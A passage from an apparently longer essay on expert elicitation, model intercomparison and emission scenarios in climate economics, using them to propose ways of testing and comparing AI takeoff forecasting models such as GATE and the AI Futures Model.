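Kriegler, Hall and colleagues (2009), in *Imprecise probability assessment of tipping points in the climate system*, asked about physical changes instead of money. They consulted 52 climate scientists, 43 of whom gave probabilities of major changes in the Atlantic overturning circulation, the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets, the Amazon rainforest and the El Niño cycle. The scientists considered three ranges of warming up to the year 2200.

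Each expert could give a lower and an upper bound instead of a single probability. An expert who thinks a collapse has between a 10% and a 60% chance can say so, without having to pick 35% and appear to know more than they do. From these bounds, Kriegler and colleagues calculated a conservative minimum for the chance of triggering at least one of the five changes: 16% for warming of 2 to 4°C above the 2000 level, and 56% for more than 4°C. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's announcement, *The odds of tipping* (2009), reported these minimums as the chance itself, so readers could easily miss that the experts' answers allowed for higher probabilities.

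Expert elicitation collects no new data, so critics sometimes object that it adds no scientific information. Kriegler and colleagues answered that a summary of what experts know still helps people who have to make decisions. Someone planning a sea wall has to assume a future sea level whether or not new data arrive.

The ice-sheet study is the most thorough of the climate elicitations. Models of ice sheets could not reliably predict how fast the ice would slide into the sea, so the University of Bristol glaciologist Jonathan Bamber and his colleagues asked 22 experts instead. Kurowicka, Aspinall and Cooke describe the design in *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks* (2024). The experts met in 2018 at two two-day workshops, one in the United States and one in Britain. They judged snowfall, surface melt and the flow of ice into the ocean for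 each of three ice sheets, at four dates and under two warming scenarios, 72 quantities in all. They also answered the 16 test questions from glaciology.

The analysts specified temperatures instead of emissions to keep the experts' views about ice separate from their views about how strongly carbon dioxide warms the planet. They also asked the experts how the quantities depend on each other. For example, if the flow of ice from Greenland exceeded an expert's 95th percentile, how likely would surface melt be to exceed its own 95th percentile? If the two were independent, the answer would be 5%. A higher answer means that the bad outcomes tend to occur together.

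Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2019), in *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*, report how much the ice sheets would add to the sea level by 2100:

| Scenario | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 2°C of warming | 26 cm | 81 cm |
| 5°C of warming | 51 cm | 178 cm |

Allowing for dependence raised the estimates by about 15%. After adding the expansion of warming seawater and the melting of glaciers, Bamber and colleagues found that total sea-level rise in the hotter scenario exceeded two metres at the 95th percentile, more than twice the upper value the IPCC gave in 2013. The experts had also become less certain since 2013, mainly because they had learned more about how unstable the ice might be.

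The elicitation thus gave coastal planners a range that the models could not provide. According to the University of Bristol's *Expert judgement provides better understanding of the effect of melting ice sheets* (2019), the experts also discussed poorly understood processes that might matter a great deal, such as the collapse of tall ice cliffs. An expert can allow for such a process when estimating a 95th percentile even if nobody has written an equation for it.

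None of this shows that the two-metre figure is right. The analysts could look up the answers to the 16 test questions, but nobody will know the sea level of 2100 for about 75 years. Cooke and colleagues concede that the advantage of the weights might not extend to the target questions if the differences between experts come from factors specific to the test questions. The experts may also rely on the same sources. Richard Tol has written that researchers on climate damage form a small, close-knit community that may be prone to groupthink. Members of such a group can agree because they have all read the same few papers, and Cooke's method does not detect this because it scores each expert separately.

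### Pindyck's replacement for the models

In *The Social Cost of Carbon Revisited* (2019), Robert Pindyck tried out his proposal to replace the damage function with experts' probabilities of catastrophe. He surveyed economists and climate scientists, and their answers implied an average social cost of carbon of over $200 a tonne. When he removed outliers and kept only people who were very confident in their answers, the average fell to between $80 and $100. Both figures were well above the US government's estimate at the time.

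Pindyck's result changed by more than a factor of two depending on whose answers he counted, and he chose them partly by how confident the experts were. Confidence is a poor substitute for an accuracy test. Three-quarters of the experts in Cooke and colleagues' data failed such a test, and most of those who failed had credentials. Pindyck replaced an arbitrary formula with an arbitrary selection of people, though the selection is easier to see, and a reader can ask what the figure would have been with a different one.

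### The same question in two wordings

AI researchers have mostly run surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) describes the largest, which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2023. The group contacted people who had published at leading AI conferences and in a leading journal, and 2,778 of them, about 15%, answered.

Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

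The two dates are 69 years apart, although they should be close together, because occupations consist of tasks and machines that can do all tasks should be able to do all occupations. Grace and colleagues assigned the wording at random, so a difference between the two groups of people is unlikely to explain the gap. One possible cause is that the second group first had to think about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have reminded them of obstacles that the word "task" doesn't bring to mind. The form of the answer also mattered, since people who gave the probability of reaching the goal by a certain year tended to imply later dates than people who gave the year for a certain probability.

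A large sample does not reduce this kind of error. It makes the average answer to each wording more precise, but the two averages still disagree. In the 2022 AI Impacts survey, the date for tasks was 2060, so a year of rapid progress moved the forecast by 13 years, far less than the change of wording did.

An interviewer could have caught the problem by asking each person both questions and pointing out the contradiction. Some respondents would probably have moved the first date and others the second, and the analysts would have learned what each person believed. Definitions in takeoff models need the same kind of questioning, because Davidson's estimate concerns AI that could *readily* do all cognitive tasks, and experts could easily disagree about what counts as "readily".

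### Forecasts that events overtook

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to improve forecasts, has a better record of checking its experts. In 2022 it ran a tournament for AI specialists and for superforecasters, people who had done unusually well in earlier forecasting contests, and in 2025 it compared their forecasts with what had happened. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and the specialists 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, by 2025. AI reached that standard in July 2025.

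The institute also set up a standing panel in 2025 that answers new questions about AI at regular intervals. One question was about FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Fewer than a quarter of the experts thought that AI would solve practically all of them by the end of 2030. In July 2025, the best AI had solved about 5% of the problems in the hardest tier. In September 2026, Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, declared that tier saturated, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) from QbitAI, a Chinese technology news site.

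The panel's longer-range forecasts remained cautious. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the institute reported answers from April and May 2026 about artificial general intelligence, which it defined as AI better than a top professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the experts' median year was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

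The 2050 median is easy to misread because it is conditional on the AI arriving before 2100. Someone who thinks the AI has an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, with a median of 2050 if it does, gives it only a 40% chance of arriving by 2050. Their overall median is therefore later than 2050.

The institute itself said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. A reader might then move the 2050 date earlier, but it isn't clear by how much. An expert can be wrong about when AI will solve hard mathematics problems and still be right about how long it will take to outdo the best lawyers.

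### Test questions that resolve within months

Analysts can test AI experts on questions about the future that resolve soon, which the ice-sheet researchers could not do because estimates for 2100 can't be scored in time to be useful. In January, AI experts can state percentiles for that December's benchmark scores, company revenues and chip prices, and the analysts can calculate weights at the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute already collects forecasts of this kind, so Cooke's method would need little new infrastructure.

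However, the questions must not all depend on the same thing. Results on different AI benchmarks tend to rise together when a new generation of models arrives. Calleo shows that if every pair of test questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, any number of questions is worth at most about 15 independent ones. At 0.5 the limit is about seven. If AI advanced unusually fast one year, everyone who had expected fast progress would score well, whether they had understood the reasons or were simply enthusiastic. Fifty benchmark questions could then test little more than whether someone had predicted the speed of progress that year.

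A skilled forecaster of benchmarks may know little about takeoff. An expert who believes in the constant doubling time of the 2025 timelines model and one who believes in its shrinking doubling time would give nearly the same percentiles for the coming year. They would get nearly the same score, so the test could not distinguish them, even if their later forecasts were far apart.

The Forecasting Research Institute compared its tournament participants' accuracy on questions that had already resolved with their estimates of long-run dangers, such as the chance of human extinction, and found no clear relationship. The participants who forecast the next three years accurately included both optimists and pessimists about the century. Short-term skill may still be relevant to long-term questions, which nobody can yet score, but weighting people by their short-term scores would not have settled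 the disagreement.

Takeoff also depends on decisions by companies and governments. Colson and Cooke warn that there may be no experts who can predict outcomes that depend heavily on how people behave. Analysts can avoid part of this problem by fixing some conditions in advance, as the ice-sheet team did. They might ask experts how fast AI research would go if computing power tripled every year and no government intervened, and leave other people to estimate the chance of intervention.

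The most useful test questions would be about parts of the takeoff process itself. In 2025, METR ran an experiment in which experienced programmers worked on their own projects, with AI tools randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. Economists and machine-learning specialists had predicted that AI would cut the time per task by nearly 40%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI. The tools have improved greatly since then, so the figure is out of date, but the experiment showed within months that the experts had badly mispredicted a quantity used in takeoff models. Similar experiments could measure how much faster a research team works with twice as many chips, or how much a better AI improves the team's choice of experiments.

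When no experiment has measured a quantity, Cooke and colleagues advise describing one that is possible in principle and asking experts to predict the result. Few experts have an opinion about $\phi$, the exponent in GATE that makes software improvements harder to find. But they can estimate how many months a company would need to double its software efficiency if it doubled its research spending, and analysts can calculate $\phi$ from the answers. Analysts should also ask how likely extreme values of different quantities are to occur together, as the ice-sheet team did. If software progress and AI's research skill tend to be high at the same time, a simulation that draws them independently will produce too few very fast takeoffs.

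## Model intercomparison

An expert panel can supply a value for $\phi$, but it can't show how much GATE's forecast would change if the equation containing $\phi$ were different. Other models use different equations, and in a model intercomparison, several teams run their models on the same inputs to find out why the outputs differ. Climate economists have done this for more than thirty years, but takeoff modellers have done little more than list each other's forecast dates.

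### How a comparison works

*Towards an open model intercomparison platform for integrated assessment models scenarios* (Fujimori, Krey et al., 2025) describes the usual procedure for comparing models. The organisers choose a research question and write a protocol that lists the scenarios to run and the variables to report. If every team uses the same population, economic growth and climate policy, those inputs can't explain a difference in the results. The teams upload their output to a shared database in a common format. The organisers then check that each model matches the historical record, that its projections for the next few years are feasible (a nuclear plant can't open next year if nobody has started building it), and that the parts add up to the totals. They release the data after they publish their paper.

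When two models disagree, a full run doesn't show which component is responsible, so the organisers can use diagnostic runs to isolate one component at a time. They might give every model the same emissions and compare only the warming, then give them all the same warming and compare only the damage.

A disagreement can also expose a plain mistake. *Developing Guidelines for Working with Multi-Model Ensembles in CMIP* (Katzenberger, Perez-Carrasquilla and colleagues) mentions El Niño forecasts in which one result stood out. Researchers traced it to a previously unknown flaw in the reconstruction of past weather that the forecasts relied on.

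### From Stanford to the IPCC

Stanford University's Energy Modeling Forum published its first study in 1977. In 1993 it compared ten models' estimates of the cost of controlling carbon emissions, and by 2013 one of its comparisons covered 18 models. Since about 2010, most new comparisons have come from projects funded by the European Union.

The IPCC used to commission scenarios itself, including forty for a special report in 2000. According to *Design principles for the IPCC emission scenario ensemble* (Nappo, 2026), this practice ended after participants at a 2005 workshop worried about a conflict of interest if the IPCC both created and assessed scenarios, particularly since many of the assessors were modellers. The IPCC has since assessed whatever researchers choose to submit. Researchers submitted more than 2,000 global scenarios for its 2022 report, and nearly 1,700 passed a basic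 check. Fujimori and colleagues start from a smaller total of 1,336 and count 937 that came from model comparisons.

Researchers who model the physical climate control their comparisons more tightly. Their Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) sets standard experiments for every participating model and strict rules for submitting results.

### Three models, one component at a time

To produce the US government's first official social cost of carbon, an interagency working group in 2010 ran DICE, FUND and PAGE with the same five scenarios for population, growth and emissions, the same uncertainty about how strongly carbon dioxide warms the planet, and the same discount rates. The models still gave different estimates. At a 3% discount rate, the average harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2010 was about $28 in DICE, $30 in PAGE and $6 in FUND, according to the working group's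 technical document. The group gave the three models equal weight and published a figure of $21.

DICE and PAGE produced matching averages but different worst-case estimates, with PAGE's 95th percentile about twice as high as DICE's.

Rose, Diaz and Blanford (2017) looked for the causes by feeding the same inputs through each component of the three models and recording the intermediate results. They first compared how much warming each model produces from the same emissions, then how much damage from the same warming. PAGE tends to produce a long tail of very high costs. DICE's results are more tightly bunched, and FUND's include cases where an extra tonne does good, because FUND counts benefits of mild warming such as lower heating bills. Rose and colleagues traced these tendencies to particular features of the models, and found that some differences were artefacts of how the modellers had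 implemented a calculation.

The climate components alone convert trapped heat into warming differently, cover different gases besides carbon dioxide, and use time steps of different lengths, according to the National Academies' *Assessment of Approaches to Updating the Social Cost of Carbon* (2016). The differences in time step widened the official range just as a scientific disagreement would have, though they don't reflect any uncertainty about the climate. The National Academies called an earlier report by Rose and colleagues one of the few systematic comparisons of the three models, although by 2016 the government had been using their average for six years.

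### Do the numbers or the models matter more?

In *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment of Climate Change*, Gillingham, Nordhaus and colleagues (2018) tested whether uncertain parameters or the choice of model explains more of the spread in results. They used DICE, FUND and four larger models, and varied population growth, productivity growth and climate sensitivity, which is the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide.

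A full Monte Carlo simulation would have been difficult, perhaps impossible, for the larger models, so each team ran its model on a grid of values around its usual settings. One run, for example, raised annual population growth by 0.22 percentage points. Gillingham and colleagues fitted a regression to each model's results as a quick stand-in for the model. They estimated probability distributions for the three inputs separately, then drew thousands of values from them and ran these through the stand-ins.

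In most cases, productivity growth affected the results far more than population or climate sensitivity did. This makes sense because growth compounds, so an extra half a percentage point a year makes the economy about 49% larger after 80 years. Together, the three parameters seemed to matter more than which of the six models was used.

A standard formula separates the two sources of spread:

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y)=E_m[\operatorname{Var}(Y\mid m)]+\operatorname{Var}_m(E[Y\mid m])$$

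$Y$ is an output such as warming in 2100, and $m$ is the model. The first term is the average variance within each model, which comes from the parameters, and the second is the variance between the models' averages. Suppose three models give average warming of 3.5, 3.9 and 4.3°C, each with a standard deviation of 0.9°C. The first term is 0.81 and the second is 0.11, so the choice of model accounts for 12% of the total. Now suppose thawing permafrost, which all three models lack, would add 0.3°C. Every average is then 0.3°C too low, but the formula still gives 12%.

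The finding therefore applies to differences among the participating models. Gillingham and colleagues acknowledge that their study covers model uncertainty only to a limited extent.

In *Synthesis of evidence yields high social cost of carbon*, Moore and colleagues (2024) collected 1,823 estimates of the social cost of carbon from 147 studies, including many in which economists had changed a model's structure. Three changes strongly affected the estimates: letting the damage from warming persist, representing the climate system differently, and giving more weight to losses suffered by poor people. They also surveyed the researchers who wrote the studies, who thought that the literature contained too few of these structural changes and that its average estimate was therefore too low.

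To correct for this, Moore and colleagues trained a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees, to predict an estimate from the features of the study behind it. They then used it to generate the distribution of estimates the literature would show if its studies had the mix of features the experts considered appropriate. With extreme values removed, the published estimates for 2020 averaged $132 per tonne of carbon dioxide. The reweighted average was $283, with a 5th to 95th percentile range of $32 to $874.

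The two studies seem to contradict each other on how much structure matters because Gillingham and colleagues compared six existing models, whose builders had made many of the same choices, such as leaving out lasting damage to growth. Comparing existing models therefore tends to understate how much structure could matter. The $283 is still not a measurement, because it depends on the experts' views of which features belong in a model. The random forest, like Howard and Sterner's regression, also can't estimate the effect of a process that no study includes.

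### When agreement misleads

An "ensemble of opportunity" is a set of results collected because they were available. It isn't a random sample of possible models or futures. Beath, Smith and colleagues (2026) note in *A weighting framework to improve the use of emissions scenario ensembles* that a few models and projects can dominate such a set and bias any statistic calculated from it.

About 90% of the scenarios in the IPCC's 2022 report assume a middle-of-the-road future for population, growth and cooperation, according to Nappo. Half of them cluster around a world population of slightly over 9 billion in 2100, when the United Nations' median projection was nearly 11 billion. Modellers probably chose the middle-of-the-road future partly because they thought it the most plausible. Models also often fail to find a way to meet a strict temperature target in a world of regional conflict, and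 a run without a solution produces no scenario to submit. Nappo concludes that neither the average scenario nor the range covering the middle half of scenarios has any probabilistic meaning.

Beath and colleagues try to make up for the imbalance by giving each scenario a weight:

$$w=\frac{R\,Q}{D}$$

$R$ measures how relevant the scenario is to the question, $Q$ measures its quality, and $D$ grows with the number of similar scenarios in the set. Applying the diversity part to 97 scenarios that limit warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot moved the median year in which greenhouse gas emissions reach net zero from 2098 to 2088. The median year for carbon dioxide alone barely changed. A committee that used the unweighted median would have set its greenhouse gas target ten years later because some modelling projects had submitted more scenarios than others.

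Weights can correct for too many copies of one view, but they can't represent a view that nobody submitted. Averaging has the same limit. If $n$ models each have a typical error of $\sigma$, and the correlation between any two of the errors is $\rho$, the typical error of their average is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

With independent errors ($\rho=0$), averaging three models cuts a typical error of $20 to about $12, and adding more models would keep reducing it. With a correlation of 0.5, averaging three models cuts it only to $16, and averaging an unlimited number would leave it at $14. A harm that every model omits makes them all wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount, so averaging hardly reduces that error.

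DICE, FUND and PAGE are likely to share errors, because their builders read the same damage studies and some drew on each other's estimates. Another problem is that the $21 average treats differences between the models as a matter of chance. If only one of the three includes some harm, the average counts that harm at a third of its size, as if there were a two-in-three chance that it didn't exist, though nobody had estimated such a chance. The average also depended on which models the group chose. Without FUND it would have been $29, and without PAGE about $17.

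Katzenberger and colleagues cite many studies in physical climate science in which the average of several models matched observations better than any single model did, because some of the errors cancelled out. They add that the advantage isn't universal, and that biases remain in the average when most of the models share components or tuning methods. Climate physicists can check their averages against past temperatures and rainfall, but the working group couldn't do this for the cost of warming that had not happened yet.

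Agreement between models is more informative when the modellers had reason to look for exceptions. None of the IPCC's scenarios that limit warming to 1.5°C has emissions peaking later than 2025. Many teams had tested how long the world could delay cutting emissions, so their failure to find a later date is evidence that a later peak would not meet the target, at least in models of this type.

### Who decides what to compare

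Fujimori and colleagues want to open the comparisons to anyone with a suitable model. A central body, perhaps the modellers' consortium IAMC, would approve proposals. The organisers would publish each protocol for comment before anyone ran it, so outsiders could object to the research question as well as the results. Currently, European projects produce most of the scenarios, and teams from countries such as India and Brazil have less influence. The main obstacles are money and staff, since more participants would mean more data to check. An open call for national scenarios has already tested part of the idea.

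Nappo is less sure what should replace the IPCC's present system. In his account, any reform affects who controls the set of scenarios, what one can validly infer from it, and whose questions it helps answer. A more structured set, with rules about which models and futures to include, would support better inferences and help more users. It would also return to the IPCC the control over politically contested choices that it gave up after 2005. Another proposal would open the database while researchers are still filling it, so that they could see what was missing and submit it. But teams could then adjust their results to match everyone else's, and agreement between them would mean less. Nappo doesn't choose between these proposals. Takeoff modellers have no intergovernmental body to protect, so they have less reason to avoid a structured design, though a comparison run by one of the competing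 teams would raise similar suspicions.

### Takeoff models side by side

In its December 2025 post, the AI Futures Project listed the dates that other groups' models give for artificial general intelligence (AGI). The table adds the project's own model and Kwa's simpler one.

| Model | Inputs | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's | His original settings | AGI | 2040 |
| Davidson's | Updated for faster progress in compute and algorithms | AGI | Late 2020s or early 2030s |
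| GATE | Median settings | AGI | 2034 |
| AI Futures Model | Lifland's settings | Automated Coder | Late 2030 |
| Kwa's | His own settings | 99% of AI research automated | About 2032 |

Most of these dates fall within a few years of each other, but they aren't yet comparable because they refer to different milestones. An Automated Coder only has to program, Davidson's AGI has to do all cognitive work, and GATE covers every task in the economy. If AI learns to write software years before it learns to run a hospital, all three models could be right and still give very different dates. They could also give the same date while differing on the progress leading up to it.

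The dates are also different statistics. The AI Futures Project took GATE's date from the model's median settings, while Lifland's late 2030 is the median of many simulations. These two methods can give results years apart, as they did for Davidson's takeoff.

Inputs also affect the comparison. Updating the inputs to Davidson's model, without changing its structure, moved its date about ten years earlier. Its original date was six years later than GATE's, so which model gives the earlier date depends on when their inputs were last updated. Investment also differs, because GATE's planner by default spends far more on AI than anyone has.

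The models share much of their structure. Davidson's model and GATE both estimate the effective compute AGI requires with the method of Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors", which worked out how much compute it would take to train something like a human brain. Their equations for automation and software progress are also similar. If effective compute grows tenfold a year and the brain-based requirement is a hundred times too high, both models would give a date for AGI about two years too late and still agree with each other.

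The AI Futures Model instead estimates how much computing power is needed from METR's measurements of task length, so its agreement with GATE would be better evidence than Davidson's agreement with GATE. But Kwa built his model as a simpler version of the AI Futures Model, so those two are hardly independent. The four models in the table use perhaps two separate ways of estimating the computing power needed.

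### A minimum protocol

A useful comparison of takeoff models would need only a few runs from each team.

| Run | What every model receives | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|---|
| Own settings | Nothing in common | The published disagreement |
| Common inputs | The same compute and investment in every year | How much of the disagreement comes from inputs |
| Automation alone | The same effective compute | How each model turns compute into automated tasks |
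| Research alone | The same automated tasks and chips | How much each model speeds up AI research |
| Scarce data | Research that yields half as much from a set year | How many months the date moves |
| Slow chip supply | Compute that grows half as fast from a set year | How many months the date moves |
| Slow deployment | A one-year delay before each new AI does any research | How many months the date moves |
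| Faster chip-making | Chip costs that fall faster as AI improves | How many months the date moves |

For the run with common inputs, GATE's users would have to switch off the planner's choice of investment and enter a fixed path. The teams would also have to agree on a single milestone. The best candidate is probably the year in which AI can do 99% of the work of AI research. Davidson's model and GATE already divide research into tasks, Kwa's model outputs this date, and the AI Futures Model has a nearby milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher. The definition has to specify whether AI can do the work or is actually doing it, because the two dates may be more than a year apart in a model with slow deployment.

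The scarce-data run can include models that have no equation for data. In GATE, a user could halve $\theta$, the constant that sets how much software progress a given amount of research produces, and the other models have similar parameters. Because the halving is a judgment, the run shows how much the answer depends on data scarcity, not how scarce data will be. If the date shifts by six months in two models and by thirty in another, the teams can use the diagnostic runs to find out whether the third model relies more on software or lacks some way of substituting chips for data.

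Without the last run, the comparison would test only obstacles, which would push every date in the same direction. The last run would also let the AI Futures Project compare a rough allowance for chip-making with GATE's worked-out equation.

Teams should submit their results before they see anyone else's, to preserve the independence that Nappo values in the IPCC's blind submissions. The organisers should report each model separately instead of publishing an average, and treat Davidson's model and GATE as closely related. They can also recalculate the results with one model left out at a time, as Beath and colleagues did with models and projects. With four models, any conclusion that disappears when one is left out has very little support.

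Comparing takeoff models would take little effort next to the climate comparisons. Anyone can use the interactive versions of the AI Futures Model and Davidson's model, so an outsider could attempt some of the runs without waiting for the teams. Epoch AI has noted that the field lacks a repository of models and benchmarking exercises, and none seems to have appeared since. The December list of dates is a partial substitute, but it doesn't include the inputs behind each date. A repository that kept every version of a model with its inputs would let anyone rerun Davidson's 2040 forecast and see which new figures brought it forward by a decade.

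## Scenarios and storylines without probabilities

A model comparison needs inputs that every team accepts. In climate research these usually come from a small set of shared scenarios, each describing one way the century could go in enough detail for a model to use. The scenarios cover things that no equation predicts well, such as whether governments will cooperate. Researchers publish them without saying how likely each one is.

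### A story and a set of numbers

The current set starts from the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs), five stories about how society might develop until 2100. The world either turns towards sustainability, carries on much as before, splits into rival regions, becomes more unequal, or grows rich on fossil fuels. Researchers then worked out numbers to fit each story, including population, economic output and the growth of cities. The IPCC's *Framing, Context and Methods* explains that researchers deliberately left new climate policies and damage from climate change out of the stories.

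Teams with integrated assessment models use these numbers to calculate emissions. To get lower emissions from the same story, they add a policy, usually a carbon price. They sort the results by radiative forcing, which is roughly the extra heat that greenhouse gases trap, in watts per square metre. According to *Scenarios* (2022), a chapter in a book on the IPCC edited by Kari De Pryck and Mike Hulme, the five stories and seven levels of forcing make a grid of 35 boxes, some of which are empty. SSP2-4.5, for example, combines the middle story with a forcing of about 4.5 watts per square metre in 2100. A climate model needs only the resulting gases and land use, so physicists can run it without resolving disagreements about economics.

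Allan, Arias and colleagues, in *Summary for Policymakers*, the summary of the IPCC's 2021 report on climate physics, use five of these combinations:

| Scenario | Story | Carbon dioxide emissions | Does warming pass 2°C this century? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSP1-1.9 | Sustainability | Net zero around 2050 | Extremely unlikely (0–5%) |
| SSP1-2.6 | Sustainability | Net zero after 2050 | Unlikely (0–33%) |
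| SSP2-4.5 | Middle of the road | Near current levels until mid-century | Extremely likely (95–100%) |
| SSP3-7.0 | Regional rivalry | Double by 2100 | Yes |
| SSP5-8.5 | Fossil-fuelled growth | Double by 2050 | Yes |

The last column gives probabilities for how the climate would respond if emissions followed each path. Nobody gives a probability for the paths themselves. Emissions depend on decisions people have not yet made, and some of those people read IPCC reports. A minister who learned that strong climate policy had a 10% chance of happening might take that as a reason not to pursue it. *Scenarios* reports that modellers have also avoided giving probabilities because they don't want anyone to mistake a scenario for a prediction.

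Past arguments about plausibility support caution about assigning probabilities to scenarios. When the IPCC published new scenarios in 2000, critics said the projected emissions were too high. Emissions then grew so fast that by 2008 people were asking whether the low scenarios had become unreachable. According to the IPCC, actual emissions from fossil fuels and industry over recent decades were roughly in the middle of the projected ranges. Probabilities assigned in 2000 would probably have given too much weight to low emissions, and those assigned in 2008 too much weight to high emissions.

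### Likelihood and confidence

The IPCC uses two scales for statements about the physical climate. The likelihood scale assigns probabilities to terms such as "very likely" (at least 90%), "likely" (at least 66%), and "very unlikely" (at most 10%). The confidence scale runs from very low to very high and rates how good the evidence is and how well it agrees.

The IPCC uses two scales, one for the probability of an outcome and one for its confidence in that judgment. It judged a collapse of the Atlantic overturning current this century very unlikely, but with only medium confidence, because climate models have known biases in simulating the current. Its very likely range for the warming from doubled carbon dioxide is 2 to 5°C, with high confidence in the lower end and medium confidence in the upper.

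A "likely range" covers the 17th to the 83rd percentile, so the real value has about a one in three chance of falling outside it, even if the models leave nothing out.

### Two metres by 2100

Ice sheets are the clearest case of a process that modellers know about but can't yet model with confidence. To allow for this, the IPCC's 2013 report took the range that covered 90% of the model results for sea level and called it "likely", its term for a probability of at least 66%. RealClimate (2021), a blog written by climate scientists, describes this step as rather ad hoc. If the errors follow a bell curve, treating a 90% range as a 66% range implies that the true spread is about 1.7 times what the models show. The relabelling was a judgmental adjustment much like Nordhaus's 25%, and the published range did not show how much of the uncertainty came from the models and how much from this adjustment.

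Since 2021, the IPCC's likely range for sea level rise has covered only processes that it can project with at least medium confidence. On that basis, it projects that sea level in 2050 will be 15 to 23 cm above the 1995–2014 average in the lowest scenario and 20 to 29 cm above it in the highest. By 2100 the range across scenarios is 28 to 101 cm, according to the Antarctic Environments Portal.

The likely range leaves out two kinds of runaway retreat, as well as floating ice shelves that might break up earlier than expected. In one kind of retreat, ice that rests on the seabed retreats into deeper water, which lets still more ice flow out. In the other, tall ice cliffs collapse under their own weight. The IPCC gives a separate outcome for these processes and shows it in a different shading on its charts. RealClimate's *Sea level in the IPCC 6th assessment report (AR6)* quotes the IPCC as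 saying that a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 and 5 metres by 2150 under very high emissions "cannot be ruled out".

A coastal planner can see from the chart that 1.01 metres is not an upper limit. If glaciologists learn next year that ice cliffs are more stable than they feared, the IPCC can shrink the second shaded area without changing the likely range. The IPCC had already done something similar with carbon budgets. Its 2018 special report estimated that the world could emit another 420 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and have a two-in-three chance of staying under 1.5°C. It stated separately that thawing permafrost and other poorly modelled feedbacks would reduce that budget by about 100 billion tonnes over the century.

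The weakness of the sea-level display is that "cannot be ruled out" fits a 1% chance and a 30% chance equally well. Bamber's panel of ice-sheet experts had put the chance of a similar outcome, more than two metres of rise with 5°C of warming, at about 5%. The IPCC also has a category called low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes, which it defines to include events whose probability is "not well known". Readers will take "low-likelihood" to mean a small probability, but in some of these cases nobody knows whether it is small. Robert Kopp, who worked on the report, told The Independent that the odds of crossing thresholds scientists can only poorly project increase as people push the climate further from its state of the past few thousand years.

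### The highest pathway

The two-metre outcome belongs to the highest emission scenario, and how likely *that* is has been the subject of a long and bad-tempered argument.

RCP8.5 goes back to a 2007 meeting. The IPCC wanted new pathways that spanned the published literature, and the modellers did not have time to start from scratch. They picked four published pathways for greenhouse gas concentrations, which climate modellers could use straight away, and promised to supply the social and economic stories later. RCP8.5 was the highest, reaching a forcing of 8.5 watts per square metre in 2100. The climate modeller Gavin Schmidt recalls in RealClimate's *Scenarios, schmenarios* (2026) that the aim was to cover 99% of published scenarios. The highest pathway therefore had to be near the edge of the published range. The stories arrived about a decade later as the SSPs, and SSP5-8.5, which has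 even higher carbon dioxide emissions, succeeded RCP8.5.

Many researchers nevertheless treated RCP8.5 as "business as usual", the future expected without new climate policy. *Scenarios* points out that many futures are possible without new policy, and that scenario experts insist none of them is more likely than the rest. In the 1990s, researchers had likewise kept using one high scenario as their baseline, despite guidance to use all six.

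Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters in 2020, and Roger Pielke and Justin Ritchie in 2021, warned against reading RCP8.5 this way, arguing that its assumptions, above all about future coal use, were implausible and out of date. Another objection is that the SSPs contain no climate damage, so the economy in SSP5-8.5 keeps growing as if the planet had not warmed by 3.3 to 5.7°C. Tebaldi, O'Neill and Byers, in *Climate Impacts in Scenarios*, report that some critics consider the highest scenarios implausible for this reason, and that wildfires and droughts might also undermine the lowest ones, which rely on forests to absorb carbon. How much the omission matters depends on the damage function. DICE-2023 implies a loss of 4 to 11% of output at those temperatures, which would reduce emissions somewhat but leave the scenario largely unchanged. Weitzman's curve gives a 25% loss at 5°C.

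The argument resumed in 2026, when researchers published new scenarios for the next round of climate model runs, CMIP7. Some commentators presented them as an admission that the old high pathway had been wrong. Schmidt calls this bad faith. Every round of model runs gets new scenarios, he writes, because each set has to match what has happened since the last one. He accepts that the assumptions behind both the highest and the lowest SSPs look less plausible than they once did. But climate models respond only to gases, and the same warming can also come from lower emissions if the climate turns out to be more sensitive. When the IPCC wanted to describe a world 3 or 4°C warmer, only the SSP5-8.5 runs got hot enough in enough models to give an average. The new set keeps a high scenario, which reaches 8.5 watts per square metre about 20 years later than RCP8.5.

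One of his examples is more doubtful. Even when run with RCP8.5, ice-sheet models melted Greenland more slowly than satellites and other instruments show, so he suggests that exaggerated warming might produce more realistic results from a model that reacts too weakly. That may be true of Greenland's ice, but it offsets one error with another of unknown size, and the same warming would overstate effects that a model already gets right, such as crop losses.

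Schmidt and the critics are mostly talking about different uses of RCP8.5. It is useful for studying what 4°C of warming does to an ice sheet, but it is a poor basis for telling a city what to expect in 2080 if nobody passes another climate law, because that depends on how much coal the world burns. Schmidt complains that consultants and banks have treated such projections as real predictions, and that people who plan adaptation have often assumed one pathway to be the most likely. He also thinks updates take far too long, about a decade, when yearly ones should be possible. The modellers had already finished their runs by the time the critics made their case.

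### Five futures for AI

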